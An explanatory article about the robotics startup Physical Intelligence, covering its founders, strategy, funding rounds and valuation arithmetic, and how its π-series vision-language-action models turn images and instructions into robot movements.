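# Physical Intelligence, the robotics startup valued at $5.6 billion

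## The company and what it is trying to build

Physical Intelligence, a robotics startup in San Francisco, is building a single AI model that it hopes will run any robot from any manufacturer. Investors valued the company at $5.6 billion in its November 2025 funding round. *Physical Intelligence raises $600M to advance robot foundation models* (The Robot Report, 2025) put its total funding at $1.1 billion. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026), citing Bloomberg, gave a valuation of $11.5 billion for a later round and about $20 billion for talks in October 2026.

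The company was founded in early 2024. *Physical Intelligence*, a page by the investor Redpoint, lists seven founders, most of them robotics researchers. Karol Hausman (the chief executive), Brian Ichter and Quan Vuong came from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Sergey Levine is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and Chelsea Finn is a professor at Stanford. Lachy Groom was an executive at the payments company Stripe, then a technology investor. Adnan Esmail was senior vice president of engineering at Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons. In an essay for Colossus, Esmail wrote that he had spent his career on drones, missiles and vehicles that could in theory do almost anything, and that most autonomous robots were still "puppets on strings". Levine was cautious about how quickly that would change, predicting "a long and very serious research effort" in Bloomberg's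 *Physical Intelligence Is Building a Brain for Robots*, the company's first public interview.

### Why each new task costs so much

A factory robot usually replays positions that a technician has stored in it. The technician uses a hand-held control box, called a teach pendant, to move the arm to each point on its route and record the position, then puts the points in order. According to *Location-Independent Robot-Assisted Finishing Using Digital Twins and Extended Reality* (2026), this has been the standard method for decades. It is slow for a complicated part with many points, and the technician has to know that particular model of robot. *KUKAloha* (2026), a paper on steering construction robots, adds that the work requires expert knowledge of how the joints move together and which coordinate frame a command refers to.

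There are ways to make programming a robot easier. A worker can guide the arm through the motion by hand, which takes no programming skill but interrupts production. Software can also compute the route from a design drawing, so nobody has to stand next to the robot, but somebody still has to adapt the route for each one-off part. Cobots, robot arms designed to work alongside people, have simpler interfaces. But *Automating Manual Tasks through Intuitive Robot Programming and Cognitive Robotics* (2026) reports that even cobots need a good deal of manual adjustment after a minor change to the product or the process.

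All this labour adds to the cost of automation. According to The Robot Report's summary of *The State of Industrial Robotics*, Sanneman, Fourie and Shah (2020) found that robot hardware had become cheaper but was only a small fraction of the cost of automating a manufacturing line. A car plant can spread the rest of the cost over years of identical welds, but a small business mostly can't. Tobi Springenberg, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, gave the example of folding little cardboard boxes for chocolates, a real job that is too expensive to automate in the classical way. He was speaking on *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a podcast from Sequoia Capital, another of the company's investors.

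Returning a robot arm to stored points works for welding because the seam is rigid and sits in the same spot every time, but it is poorly suited to folding laundry because a shirt has no fixed shape. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0* (2024), the post that introduced the company's first model, a robot can sometimes fold a single T-shirt by repeating a script, provided the shirt lies flat on the table. The script fails if the shirt comes out of a tangled pile, because laundry crumples differently each time. The robot has to look at the shirt before choosing each motion, many times in a row. Small errors also carry forward. Weave, a company whose robots fold laundry, wrote in a post by Physical Intelligence (2026) that one slightly misplaced corner can affect the finished fold, and that garments differ in size, fabric, colour and shape.

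According to Hausman, most of the problem in making a robot walk is modelling its own body, which engineers can do once per robot. When a robot handles objects, he says, moving the hand from one place to another is easy, but accounting for how the object responds is hard, and that response differs for every object the robot might touch.

### From written rules to robot foundation models

Roboticists have tried several ways around this. As Hausman told Sequoia Capital, they first believed that enough engineers could write rules for every case, and the world turned out to have too many cases. They had also cut the problem into parts: perception to locate the object, planning to choose a path, control to execute it. When learning from data came in, they trained each part separately. That worked better than rules, but it kept breaking at the handovers between the parts. So researchers trained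 one network end to end, from camera pixels straight to movements. This took enormous amounts of data, and the robots still failed wherever a task called for common sense. The remedy was to start from a model that had already absorbed a good deal about the world from images and text on the internet, and to teach it to move. (This is a founder's history, and it leads up to the thing the founder builds.)

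A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The best-known early example is RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023 and which let robots carry out many handling tasks, some of them new to the model. Vuong contributed to RT-2 and its predecessor, RT-1, according to AI Engineer's *Quan Vuong*. Also in 2023, a large group of robotics laboratories pooled recordings from their robots in a collection called Open X-Embodiment. When Physical Intelligence trained π0 in 2024, it started from a model already trained on internet-scale data, as RT-2's developers had, and then trained it on a mix of Open X-Embodiment and its own recordings.

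The "embodiment" in that name is a particular robot body, with its arms, joints, grippers and cameras. A program for one embodiment rarely works on another. The company's own recordings for π0 came from eight robots, including single arms, pairs of arms and mobile machines. The recorded tasks included clearing dishes, routing cables, assembling boxes and packing food.

Most of this data consists of demonstrations, or recordings of a task done correctly. To make one, a person usually steers the robot remotely, which is called teleoperation, while the system logs camera images and the robot's movements. Developers of language models can take text from the web, but no comparable store of robot movements exists, so people have to produce it hour by hour. Learning therefore did not by itself make robots cheap to set up. A robot trained from scratch needs many demonstrations recorded on that machine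 for that job, so the cost of collecting data replaces the cost of programming.

A robot foundation model is one large model, trained on many robots and tasks, that is meant to serve as the starting point for any robot application. Developers adapt it to a particular task or robot by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. Physical Intelligence compares this to a person who learns a new skill quickly because of a lifetime of other experience. If the comparison holds, each new job needs only a modest number of demonstrations, and the expensive general training happens once for everybody.

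Some authors use "VLA" and "robot foundation model" as synonyms. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026), a survey from Siemens and the University of Wuppertal, classifies VLAs as one kind of robot foundation model. It defines a robot foundation model as one that adapts to varied tasks, settings and hardware with little dedicated engineering. A model can meet this definition without understanding language, but not if it does only one job on one machine, however well it does it. Physical Intelligence's models are designed as VLAs. How adaptable they are has to be established by testing, and much of the company's value depends on the result.

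### Selling the software and leaving the robots to others

Physical Intelligence decided at the outset to make no hardware, whereas many robotics companies build a humanoid or a machine for a particular job and write the software for it. The company told Bloomberg in 2024 that it would buy a variety of robots, train its models on them, and try to gather the largest robot dataset yet.

Hausman's reason is that intelligence has always been the bottleneck. More than a decade ago, he says, robots could already clean an entire house if a person teleoperated them, so the arms and grippers were good enough and only the intelligence to control them was missing. When Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital challenged this by pointing to the much finer robot hands that have appeared lately, Hausman replied that better hands may raise the limit of what a robot could do, but that robots with simple grippers still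 can't do as much on their own as they can with a human operator. The teleoperation argument shows that hardware wasn't what kept robots from tidying a house. But the business depends on one company being able to make the intelligence separately and have it work in everybody else's machines, which the argument doesn't show.

Willow Garage and Rethink Robotics had much the same ambitions before Physical Intelligence. Willow Garage, formed in 2006, spent years on general-purpose software that different robots could share. A number of companies and developers adopted the software, but Bloomberg notes that no great leap in robot intelligence followed, and Willow Garage wound down in 2014. Rethink Robotics tried to build robots that learned jobs by copying movements people showed them. Physical Intelligence's approach is new in using a large model that contains internet knowledge and is trained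 on data from many robots.

Physical Intelligence wants to provide a ready-made "physical intelligence layer" for other companies' products, using the same business model as language-model companies. A programmer who wants an app to understand language can have it send requests to an existing model over an API, a connection through which one program uses another, instead of training a new model. Without a similar layer for machines, a firm that wants to put a robot to work has to write its own controllers, build its own data pipelines and train its own models before it can start on the application.

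Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a test version of such a service, which the company opened in October 2026. A developer records demonstrations on its own robot, uploads them, and starts a fine-tuning run on computers that Physical Intelligence manages. The finished model stays on the company's servers, and the robot connects to it over the network. The developer watches where the robot fails, records more demonstrations of those situations, and repeats the process. The company says it leaves the applications to others because construction, surgery and warehouse work are each hard enough to occupy a whole firm.

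The second motive is to collect data. The web has no large supply of robot movements to train on, so Hausman expects working robots to become the largest source of training material. He calls the cost of collecting it negative, since the robots would be doing paid work in the meantime. Customers would supply both money and experience, so a company with many of them would pull ahead of one with few. But the models must be good enough to do paid work before the data starts to flow.

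The service falls some way short of the stated goal. On its home page, Physical Intelligence says it wants a model that will control "any robot to do any task". In their survey, Kube and colleagues rank methods of robot control from fixed scripts at the bottom to generalist control at the top, where a robot takes on an unfamiliar task from an instruction or a demonstration on the spot, much as a new worker would. The home page describes generalist control, but a service in which customers upload data and fine-tune belongs one level below, which they call foundational. Kube and colleagues think that getting from there to generalist control will take robust adaptation on the job, dependable instruction-following and safe behaviour under uncertainty. A business could do well at the foundational level, but it would be a different business, with more work left for each customer.

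### The models by name

The company names its main models with the Greek letter pi and a version number. π0, pronounced "pi-zero", came out in October 2024 as a prototype. Hausman describes its purpose as capability: if people can collect data for a task on some robot, the model should be able to learn that task. In February 2025 the company released π0 with open weights, publishing the model's parameters for anyone to download and run, and people have since tried its open models on driving, surgical robots and farming. π0.5 followed in April 2025 and was meant to improve generalisation, with a mobile robot that could tidy a kitchen or bedroom it had never been in. π0.6 came out in November 2025 with a variant, π\*0.6, which also learns from its own attempts and from human corrections. The goal this time was performance, meaning speed and reliability. The star comes from reinforcement learning,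 the branch of AI concerned with learning by trial and reward, where it marks the best possible way of acting. In March 2026 the company added a memory for tasks longer than ten minutes and a method that speeds up learning on precise tasks. π0.7 arrived in April 2026. Physical Intelligence calls it "steerable" and claims it is a step-change in generalisation.

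## The funding rounds and what the valuations mean

Physical Intelligence reportedly has no revenue, so investors have funded its work. The company has sold shares to them four times since March 2024 and was discussing a fifth sale in October 2026. Its reported valuation rose from about $400 million to $11.5 billion over those four rounds. Much of the public information about these valuations comes from anonymous sources.

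### Four rounds and a fifth under discussion

The company first raised outside money in March 2024, in a seed round of about $70 million that reportedly valued it at $400 million. Thrive Capital led the round, and Khosla Ventures, Lux Capital, OpenAI and Sequoia Capital also took part, according to McKay's *Physical Intelligence Raises $70M to Build AI-Powered Robots for Any Application*.

Eight months later the company raised another $400 million at a valuation of $2.4 billion, figures it confirmed to CNBC (*Jeff Bezos and OpenAI invest in robot startup Physical Intelligence*, carried by NBC New York). Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, Thrive and Lux led the round, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Physical Intelligence raises $400M to create a brain* (2024). At that point the company had one model to show, π0.

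The $5.6 billion valuation dates from November 2025. Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Physical Intelligence Valued at $5.6 Billion* (2025), citing anonymous sources, reported a $600 million round led by CapitalG, the growth fund of Google's parent, Alphabet. Lux, Thrive and Bezos invested again, and the new investors included Index Ventures and T. Rowe Price. The same day, CapitalG's *Physical Intelligence (PI)* (2025) confirmed that it led the round, but gave neither the amount nor the valuation. The Robot Report took the $5.6 billion figure from Bloomberg.

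By March 2026 the company was negotiating another round. Bloomberg's *AI Robotics Lab in Talks to Nab $1 Billion* (2026) put it at about $1 billion, at a valuation of more than $11 billion, with Peter Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, set to join. Bloomberg later gave the valuation as $11.5 billion. *Physical Intelligence* (2026), from the financial data site DefiLlama, dates the round to 21 May and lists $1.05 billion at a valuation of $11 billion. DefiLlama's valuations are not very reliable, though. Its $2 billion for the November 2024 round looks like the valuation before the new money, while its $5.5 billion for the 2025 round doesn't match the valuation before or after the new money. The venture firm NEA confirms on its website that it first invested in 2026.

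The latest talks became public on 27 October 2026. Dina, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company wanted to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, and that two existing backers, Avenir and Lux, were in talks to lead the round. Bloomberg's sources said investors had become more interested after the company opened its test service to outside developers two weeks earlier. As of early December there was no public report of a completed deal, and on 23 November DefiLlama still listed the May round as the latest.

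| Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead | How firm the figures are | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | About $70 million | About $400 million | Thrive | Valuation reported, not confirmed | McKay; NBC New York |
| November 2024 | $400 million | $2.4 billion, including the new money | Bezos, Thrive and Lux | Company confirmed amount and valuation | NBC New York; SiliconANGLE |
| November 2025 | $600 million | $5.6 billion, including the new money | CapitalG | CapitalG confirmed its lead; amount and valuation from unnamed sources | Bloomberg; CapitalG |
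| 2026 (talks in March, reportedly closed in May) | About $1 billion | $11.5 billion | Not reported | Unnamed sources | Bloomberg; Dina; DefiLlama |
| October 2026 (talks only) | At least $1 billion | About $20 billion | Avenir and Lux in talks to lead | Unnamed sources; no deal reported | Dina |

Khosla Ventures and Sequoia Capital are among the best-known backers listed on the company's home page, but neither led the $5.6 billion round or any other round whose lead is known. Both invested at the seed stage, when the reported valuation was one-fourteenth as high. Sequoia invested again in November 2025, according to The Robot Report. Neither The Robot Report nor Bloomberg names Khosla as an investor in that round, though neither claims to list every investor. The company's own list also has gaps. A copy from spring 2026 leaves out Emergence Capital, a venture firm that says it became a partner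 in 2025.

### How much of the company each round bought

Physical Intelligence's $5.6 billion valuation in the November 2025 round is post-money, meaning it includes the $0.6 billion just raised. Subtracting that money gives the company's pre-money valuation of $5.0 billion, which is what the investors and the company agreed it was worth before the new money arrived. The new investors' share is the amount they paid divided by the post-money valuation (0.6 / 5.6), or about 10.7% of the company.

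Investors' valuation of Physical Intelligence rose by a factor of about 2.1 between the two rounds, from $2.4 billion after the previous investment (post-money) to $5.0 billion before the new one (pre-money). Comparing the headline valuations of $5.6 billion and $2.4 billion gives 2.3, which overstates how much investors changed their minds because the $5.6 billion includes the $600 million in new cash.

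The same calculations for the other rounds require assumptions, because it isn't always clear from the reports whether a valuation includes the new money. The table below is based on the assumptions that it always does and that both 2026 amounts are exactly $1 billion.

| Round | Pre-money valuation | Share sold | Multiple of the previous post-money valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | $330 million | 17.5% | – |
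| November 2024 | $2.0 billion | 16.7% | 5.0 |
| November 2025 | $5.0 billion | 10.7% | 2.1 |
| 2026 | $10.5 billion | 8.7% | 1.9 |
| October 2026 (talks) | $19.0 billion | 5.0% | 1.7 |

After a slower 2025, investors have been raising their estimate of the company faster in 2026. The valuation has grown by a smaller multiple in each round, but the rounds have also come closer together. It rose 2.1-fold over a year, then 1.9-fold in about six months, a pace that would multiply it by about 3.5 in a year. The October talks imply roughly the same pace.

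The earliest backers have made large gains on paper. Each dollar invested in the seed round was worth about $19.50 at the $11.5 billion valuation, after multiplying the increases from each later round (roughly 5.0 × 2.1 × 1.9). Every round creates new shares, so a 1% holding after the seed round would have shrunk to about 0.68%, but its value would have risen from $4 million to about $78 million. New shares for employees would lower these figures somewhat. The gains are not cash, and shares in a private company are hard to sell.

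A high valuation also lets the company fund its research while giving up less ownership. If investors in November 2025 had still thought the company worth $2.4 billion, raising $600 million would have meant giving up 20% of it instead of 10.7%. According to The Robot Report, the company planned to spend that round on collecting more data, forming partnerships and hiring. Since people have to record robot data, the company can turn money fairly directly into training material. The extra data could help justify the high valuation if the company is right that more varied data makes better models, but otherwise the money spent on it would produce little besides more recordings.

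### What CapitalG said it was paying for

In its published reasons for investing, CapitalG wrote that people spend tens of trillions of dollars a year on physical work, and called human physical labour the largest addressable market in history. It also accepted the company's argument that the expensive general training has to be paid for only once. CapitalG praised the founders, and already had some acquaintance with Groom through Stripe, where he had been an executive and it was a longtime investor.

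CapitalG cited π\*0.6, the variant that learns from its own attempts, as evidence that the approach works. It reported success rates above 90% and more than doubled throughput (the number of tasks a robot completes per hour), and called the result "production-ready reliability". Physical Intelligence had announced the model three days earlier. CapitalG may well have seen more than the public had, but it was a new shareholder describing the company's own experiments, so its statement isn't independent confirmation of the results. It didn't mention sales, and its description of factories that adapt to new work "in days, not quarters" was a forecast.

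With a market that big, an investor can rationally pay $5.6 billion for a company that will probably fail. Suppose a buyer wants an average return of 20% a year for ten years. Money growing at that rate multiplies by about 6.2, so shares bought for $5.6 billion have to be worth about $35 billion on average at the end. If the buyer sees a one-in-ten chance of great success and expects to lose everything otherwise, the shares have to be worth about $350 billion if the company succeeds. That would be an enormous company, but $350 billion is only a few percent of what CapitalG says people spend on physical work in a year.

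Now run the same calculation at $20 billion. The buyer needs either a success worth about $1.2 trillion at the old odds, or the old $350 billion at odds of about 36%. Somebody paying that price in late 2026 therefore has to believe that the prize is much larger than it seemed a year earlier, or that success is much likelier, or has to settle for a lower return. (Later funding rounds would dilute the buyer, which raises the bar further.)

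The weak point in this valuation is the estimated one-in-ten chance that Physical Intelligence will take over a large part of the world's physical work. Nobody has a good way to measure that chance for a new kind of company. An investor who thinks it is 5% should pay half as much as one who thinks it is 10%, and I doubt any experiment published so far could show which of them is right.

### What a private price can and cannot show

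A funding round is better evidence than an opinion, because the investors put money behind it and have often seen results that the company keeps private. The November 2025 round is the most informative because CapitalG, which invested in it, appears on none of the earlier lists of backers and so seems to have had no existing shares whose value it could raise by paying more. Avenir and Lux, which were in talks to lead the next round at $20 billion, know the company better than a newcomer would, and they would be paying the high price themselves. But a higher price would also increase the value they can report for the shares they already own.

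The valuation in a funding round reflects only the views of the investors who bought shares. A startup may approach many investors and needs just a few to agree, so the price tends to come from the more optimistic ones. Investors who declined could bet against the shares if the company were publicly traded, but they have no practical way to do that while it is private.

In November 2025 investors paid $600 million for about 10.7% of Physical Intelligence's shares. The $5.6 billion valuation comes from assuming that every other share was worth the same, but the others may have been worth less. Venture investors usually receive preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before the founders and employees receive anything. If the company had later been sold for $2 billion, investors with a standard preference could have taken back their full $600 million, while ordinary shares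 would have returned about $214 million. That protection makes it easier for investors to accept a high price. The terms of Physical Intelligence's rounds are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $5.6 billion reflects it.

The dates matter as well. News of the company's funding has tended to follow closely on its own announcements:

- π0 came out on 31 October 2024, and the company announced its $400 million round on 4 November.
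- π\*0.6 came out on 17 November 2025, and Bloomberg reported the $5.6 billion valuation on 20 November.
- The memory system came out on 3 March 2026, and Bloomberg reported the next talks on 27 March.
- The test service for developers opened on 13 October 2026, and Bloomberg reported the $20 billion talks on 27 October.

Investors negotiate for weeks, so they had probably seen the work before the public did, and a company has good reason to publish strong results while it is raising money. But outside researchers could hardly have tested π\*0.6 in three days. Unless the investors ran their own trials, they based the valuation on the company's evidence, so citing the valuation as support for that evidence would be circular.

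### Investors who are also competitors

OpenAI invested in the seed round and again in November 2024. It is now hiring for robotics, and Dina lists it among Physical Intelligence's rivals. Alphabet is in a similar position. Its growth fund led the $5.6 billion round, and it also owns Google DeepMind, which developed RT-2.

OpenAI and Alphabet have a reason to invest in Physical Intelligence that an ordinary fund lacks. If a separate company builds the model that runs everybody's robots, their own robotics work loses much of its value, and a stake in that company makes up for part of the loss. They could therefore invest while believing that their own teams will probably win. So although they understand the technology better than most investors, their investments may be a weaker endorsement than that knowledge suggests. Bloomberg also describes CapitalG as Alphabet's independent growth fund,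 so its decision needn't reflect what DeepMind's researchers think.

Having OpenAI and CapitalG as investors carries a risk for Physical Intelligence, because large investors often receive financial reports and updates on a company's plans that could help a competitor. It is not public whether either investor has a right to this information, or what limits apply.

Some of the other backers have also invested in other robotics startups. Bezos's investment firm was already a shareholder in Generalist AI, which also builds models for robots, when it invested again in June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026). *Genesis AI Raises $500M to Rethink Robot Learning* (Voss, 2026) reported that Khosla Ventures co-led a $500 million round for Genesis AI, which makes its own robot and hands as well as a model. That round closed on 17 November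 2026, three weeks after the news of Physical Intelligence's $20 billion talks.

Venture firms often avoid backing direct competitors, so Khosla may see Physical Intelligence and Genesis AI as different enough to coexist, since only Genesis AI makes hardware. Or it may expect general-purpose robot models to become a large business but not know which company's will win. Either way, Khosla's backing is much stronger evidence that investors take the field seriously than that Physical Intelligence will outperform its competitors.

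## How the models turn images and instructions into movement

To follow an instruction such as "put the spoon in the bin", Physical Intelligence's models need the general knowledge in a large network trained on internet images and text. Large networks are slow, but a robot arm folding a shirt needs a new command every 20 milliseconds. π0, the company's first model, therefore joins a large network that interprets the scene to a small one that produces the movements, and π0.7 still uses this design. The design caused problems in training and on the robot. Between January and June 2025, Physical Intelligence published three methods to address them: FAST, knowledge insulation and real-time chunking.

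### From camera images to a second of movement

The large network is the backbone, a pretrained image-and-text model. For π0, Physical Intelligence used PaliGemma, an open model from Google with about 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The company picked it partly because it is small enough to run in real time. The small network, called the action expert, adds 300 million parameters, for 3.3 billion in all. The backbone starts with what PaliGemma learned from the internet, while the action expert's parameters start as random numbers.

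For each new plan, π0 takes in two or three camera images, the written instruction and the current angles of the robot's joints. An image encoder turns each patch of a picture into a list of numbers called a token. The words of the instruction become tokens of the same kind, so the backbone can process pictures and text as one sequence. The joint angles go to the action expert, along with 50 tokens that stand for the robot's next 50 commands.

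The two networks run side by side through 18 layers and are connected only through attention, an operation in which each token draws on the contents of other tokens. The 50 action tokens can draw on the images, the instruction and the joint angles, but the image and text tokens can't draw on the joint angles or the actions. This restriction keeps the backbone's inputs close to what it received in its original training. It also saves time, because the backbone processes the scene once and the action expert reuses the stored result each time it refines the movement.

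The model outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future motor commands predicted all at once. Each command is a list of 18 numbers, enough for the largest robot in the training data, which has two six-jointed arms, two grippers, a wheeled base and a torso that moves up and down. For smaller robots, the company fills the unused places with zeros, which lets one network control quite different robots. The fastest robots take 50 commands a second, so a chunk of 50 covers one second of movement.

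The robot usually doesn't finish a chunk. In the π0 experiments, the robots that take 50 commands a second carried out 25 commands from each chunk, then got a new chunk based on fresh images. They moved without using new camera images during those 25 commands. According to *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025), a robot that runs more of each chunk sticks to a consistent plan but responds later to anything unexpected, while one that replans very often can jump back and forth between plans.

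*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of the same layout. The backbone, Google's Gemma 3, has 4 billion parameters, a third more than π0's. The action expert has 860 million, nearly three times as many as π0's, which brings the total to about 5 billion. A chunk still contains 50 commands. The model also accepts prompts that contain more than a plain instruction. π0.5 had already added a step in which the model first outputs the next subtask as text.

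### How flow matching turns noise into commands

The action expert produces the 50 commands by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in small steps until they form a usable movement. It is trained to do this with a method called flow matching.

Let A be the chunk of commands from a demonstration, and let ε be a chunk of the same size filled with random noise. Training blends the two:

x = τA + (1 − τ)ε

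The number τ (tau) runs from 0 to 1 and marks how far the calculation has got. It has nothing to do with time on the robot's clock. At τ = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstration. In between, x moves along a straight line from one to the other. Differentiating with respect to τ gives its velocity:

dx/dτ = A − ε

The velocity is the same all along the line, and it is what the network has to learn. For each training example the program picks a demonstration, some noise and a value of τ. It gives the network the blend x, the value of τ and the observation o, meaning the images, instruction and joint angles. The network outputs a velocity v, and training reduces the squared error:

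loss = average of ‖v(x, τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

The network never receives A or ε separately, so it must predict the direction from the noisy blend and the scene. The company picks noisy blends more often than clean ones. It reasons that a camera image narrows down the right movement far more than a caption narrows down a picture, so finding roughly the right movement is the hard part.

On a working robot there is no demonstration to blend in. The program draws fresh noise, sets τ to 0 and repeatedly takes a small step of size δ in the direction the network predicts:

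x(τ + δ) = x(τ) + δ · v(x(τ), τ, o)

π0 takes ten steps of 0.1. π0.7 takes five, each twice as long.

If the right value for one joint is A = 0.8 and the noise is ε = −0.4, the velocity is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2, so each step of 0.1 adds 0.12. The value goes from −0.4 to −0.28, then −0.16, and reaches 0.8 after the tenth step. A one-second chunk for a robot with two arms has 50 commands of 14 numbers each, so the model updates 700 values this way at the same time.

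The π0 paper gives the velocity with the opposite sign, as ε − A, although it also starts from noise and adds the steps. Taken literally, this formula would give −1.2 and move the value from −0.4 to −1.6, away from the demonstration. This must be a notation error, since a model that worked that way would produce useless movements. *ScaleVLA* (2026), which presents a much larger model trained with the same method, uses A − ε. *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps ε − A but runs τ backwards from 1 to 0, which is also consistent.

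### Why the average of two good movements can be a bad one

Training a network to output the finished commands directly, with a penalty on squared error, would be simpler but can fail when demonstrations differ. Suppose an obstacle stands between the gripper and a cup, and half of the human operators went over it while the other half went under. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is halfway between the two paths, which sends the gripper into the obstacle.

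Flow matching uses a squared error too, so its network also learns an average. But it averages the velocities that lead away from one particular noisy blend, and the blend contains more information about which route to take as τ increases. If the upper route is +1 and the lower route is −1, the average velocity at τ = 0 points towards the middle, because the blend is only noise. Later, a blend above zero is more likely to have come from an upper-route demonstration, so those demonstrations count for more in the average, and the value moves further up.

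For this two-route case, one can calculate exactly what a perfectly trained network would do. If the noise is 0.5, the value sinks to about 0.35, turns around near the halfway point and reaches 1 after ten steps. If the noise is −0.5, it ends at −1. The random starting value therefore determines the route, and almost no starting value leads to a result in between. At every step, the network also computes each of the 50 action tokens using information from the others, which helps the whole chunk settle on one route instead of starting above the obstacle and finishing below it.

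Black and colleagues found the same danger in a popular method of smoothing robot movements, which averages the commands from several overlapping chunks. In simulated throwing, catching and balancing tasks, this method performed poorly even when the model's calculations took no time. The developers of π0 had also tried it and dropped it because it made their robots perform worse.

### FAST: writing movements as tokens

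Another way to avoid the average is to treat movement as text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so it can give "over" and "under" 50% each and then pick one. RT-2 and OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, divide the range of each joint into bins, usually 256, and assign a token to each bin.

Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) showed in *FAST* that bins work badly for fast robots. With 14 numbers per command and 50 commands a second, one second of shirt folding takes 700 tokens. Commands 20 milliseconds apart are almost identical, so the network can get most tokens right by copying earlier ones, and it learns little else. To isolate the effect, the researchers trained a small model to draw a smooth curve through four points. They described the same curves with between 25 and 800 values. The error rose steeply as the number of values increased, until the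 model only repeated the first value.

FAST removes this repetition by compressing each chunk before training:

1. It rescales each joint's commands so that nearly all of them lie between −1 and 1.
2. It rewrites each joint's sequence as a sum of cosine waves. Slow waves capture the overall shape of the movement and fast waves capture sudden jerks. JPEG images use the same technique.
3. It multiplies the size of each wave by ten and rounds to a whole number. Most of the fast waves become zero.
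4. It lists the slow waves of all the joints first, then merges combinations of numbers that often occur together into single tokens. Language models do something similar with common groups of letters.

Running the steps in reverse turns tokens back into commands, with a small loss from the rounding. A second of shirt folding shrinks from 700 tokens to 53. The saving is much smaller for robots that receive fewer commands per second. In a dataset with five commands a second, 35 tokens became 20.

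The models made no progress on folding T-shirts or clearing a table when trained with bins, but learned both with FAST. Pertsch and colleagues then trained π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs FAST tokens and has no action expert. It matched the original across the company's test tasks after one-fifth of the computing time, which is the source of the reported fivefold speed-up. That figure covers only training and compares two of the company's own models on its own tasks. The gain also depends on the amount of data. With less than 50 hours of data, the two versions performed about equally well, while on the larger table-clearing dataset π0-FAST needed a third as many training steps.

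Once trained, π0-FAST is much slower than π0, taking about 750 milliseconds rather than 100 to produce one second of movement on a gaming graphics card. This is because it runs a 2-billion-parameter language model once for each of 30 to 60 tokens, whereas π0 runs its 300-million-parameter action expert ten times. The robot could still do the tasks, but the tests took significantly longer. *ActionPiece* (2026) lists several newer methods from other researchers that learn the whole encoding from robot data instead of using fixed cosine waves.

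### Knowledge insulation: protecting what the backbone has learned

Pertsch and colleagues had also noticed that π0 often ignored its instructions in tests where π0-FAST followed them. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) described π0 picking up a piece of trash when told to put a spoon in a bin. They traced the problem to the way π0's two networks learn together.

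Training changes each parameter according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in that parameter would affect the error. In π0, gradients flow from the action expert back into the backbone. Because the action expert's parameters start as random numbers, its early gradients are a poor guide to how the backbone should change, and they damage some of what the backbone learned from the internet. The robot then relies more on what usually happens in a scene and less on the words of the instruction.

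Driess and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of freezing the backbone and training only the action expert, but it failed, scoring 0% in one test. PaliGemma's original training included no robot data, so its unmodified output lacks information that a robot needs for precise movement. The backbone therefore needs further training that includes robot data.

Knowledge insulation trains the two networks differently. The backbone learns to predict movements as FAST tokens while continuing to train on captions and questions about ordinary images. The action expert learns the same movements by flow matching. It can draw on the backbone through attention, but the training program stops its gradients from reaching the backbone. The program also hides the FAST tokens and the action expert's noisy commands from each other, because either could reveal the movement the other network is learning to predict.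 On the robot, only the action expert produces commands, which avoids slow token-by-token output.

On a table-clearing test, the original π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the new model to reach a similar level. The new model learned as quickly as π0-FAST and finished the task in about half the time π0-FAST took. Learning both forms of movement adds roughly 20% to the computation needed for training, but the faster learning saves more than that.

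It's less clear how much of the improvement comes from blocking the gradients. Driess and colleagues also trained a version with both lessons but no block. It had trouble following instructions when putting items in a drawer in unfamiliar surroundings, but it cleared tables well when trained for a single robot. Practice on ordinary images restored much of the ability to follow instructions even without the block, so the benefits of the two measures partly overlap. This practice mattered most for handling objects the robot had never encountered. On DROID, a public robot dataset with its own standard arm, the new method scored 0.55, against 0.49 for π0 and 0.45 for π0-FAST. Each score has a margin of 0.09 either way, so the results are only weak evidence of an improvement. Driess and colleagues call the language-following "still far from perfect".

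π0.7 uses knowledge insulation with FAST tokens. Keeping the action expert's gradients to itself has another benefit for very large models. *ScaleVLA*, whose largest model has 552 billion parameters, updates only the action-producing part during flow matching. Its developers can therefore run the enormous backbone over the training data once, store the results and reuse them.

### Real-time chunking: moving while the next plan is on its way

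At 50 commands a second, the robot uses one command every 20 milliseconds. If the model needs 100 milliseconds to produce a new chunk, the delay lasts as long as five commands.

With π0, the company let the robot wait. This causes visible pauses twice a second and makes the arm move differently from the demonstrations, which had no such pauses. The robot could instead keep following the old chunk while the model works on the next one, but the two plans may not fit together. The old one might go over an obstacle and the new one under it, so switching halfway would jerk the arm from one path to the other, and blending them would bring back the bad average.

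Real-time chunking, which Black and colleagues introduced in June 2025, makes each new chunk of commands continue the previous one. Suppose the robot has carried out 25 commands of a chunk when the model starts on the next. The robot will carry out commands 26 to 30 while the model works, so the program fixes those five as the beginning of the new chunk. The model then fills in the rest to match, much as photo software fills a gap in a picture. Commands 31 to 50 of the old chunk also influence the new one, but later commands have less influence, so the robot keeps to its strategy and can still correct it. The last 25 commands of the new chunk are entirely new.

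At each flow-matching step, the program estimates what the finished chunk will look like, compares that with the old commands and corrects the velocity to reduce the difference. The method therefore works on a model that has already been trained, but the correction raised π0.5's calculation time from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

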